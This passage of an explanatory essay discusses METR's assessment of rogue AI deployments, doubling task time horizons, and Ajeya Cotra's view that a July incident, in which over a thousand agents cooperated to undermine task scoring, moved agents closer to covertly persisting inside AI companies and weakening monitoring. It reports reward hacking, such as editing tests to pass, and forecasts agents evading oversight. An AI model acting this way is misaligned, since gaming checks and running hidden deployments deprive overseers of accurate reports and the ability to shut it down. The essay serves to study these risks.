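METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its capability measurements since then give some idea of the pace. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check.

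In the roughly eight months between the end of METR's assessment and that update, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, at the reported rate. But agents were already strong at checkable software work in March. METR thought a rogue deployment would be fragile because the agents had poor stealth and judgement, and a longer time horizon doesn't show how much those have improved. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so it would be risky to assume that stealth and judgement are still poor.

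Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the gap is closing fast. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post giving a personal view rather than METR's, Cotra says the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. The figure measures the distance travelled from the typical reward hacks of six months earlier, not the probability of a takeover. In those earlier hacks, a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on ambitious ways to undermine the scoring.

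Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a covert deployment running long-term inside an AI company. In late August, Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months, or by around the end of February 2027. Cotra did not forecast whether agents would do it or set a date for a takeover. Such a deployment, Cotra thinks, could plausibly draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control how the company develops AI.

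In the fifth premise, operators can't recall the system because it has gone somewhere else. Cotra's agents, by contrast, would stay on hardware that the company owns and could switch off. The company would keep running them because it didn't know they were there or no longer had reliable information about what they were doing. Guarding the weights wouldn't prevent this, since the weights never have to leave.

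The comparison with earlier reward hacks is a judgement based on a few known incidents, too few to establish a trend. The July agents had also ended up in an unusual situation with many impossible tasks, so the next jump may be smaller or take longer. Cotra's forecast about capability is easier to defend, because METR had already found small rogue deployments plausible in March, and models have improved since.

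In November Cotra became more worried. METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called this a much more important update than the Hugging Face attack. Cotra hadn't seen the evidence Anthropic had removed, but tried to work out how much AI must be helping the company's researchers.

A model's capability depends on how much computing is used in training and how efficient the methods are. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square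 root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present labour multiple at perhaps 10, but calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12.

If Cotra is roughly right, operators have less time to improve their controls before more capable agents arrive. Agents could also speed up work on the controls, but then the company would be relying on agents to build the systems meant to catch them. For now, operators own the hardware, and METR's evidence suggests that a determined company could shut down a rogue deployment it knew about. That is little protection if nobody looks for one. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a shared service and let the test continue.
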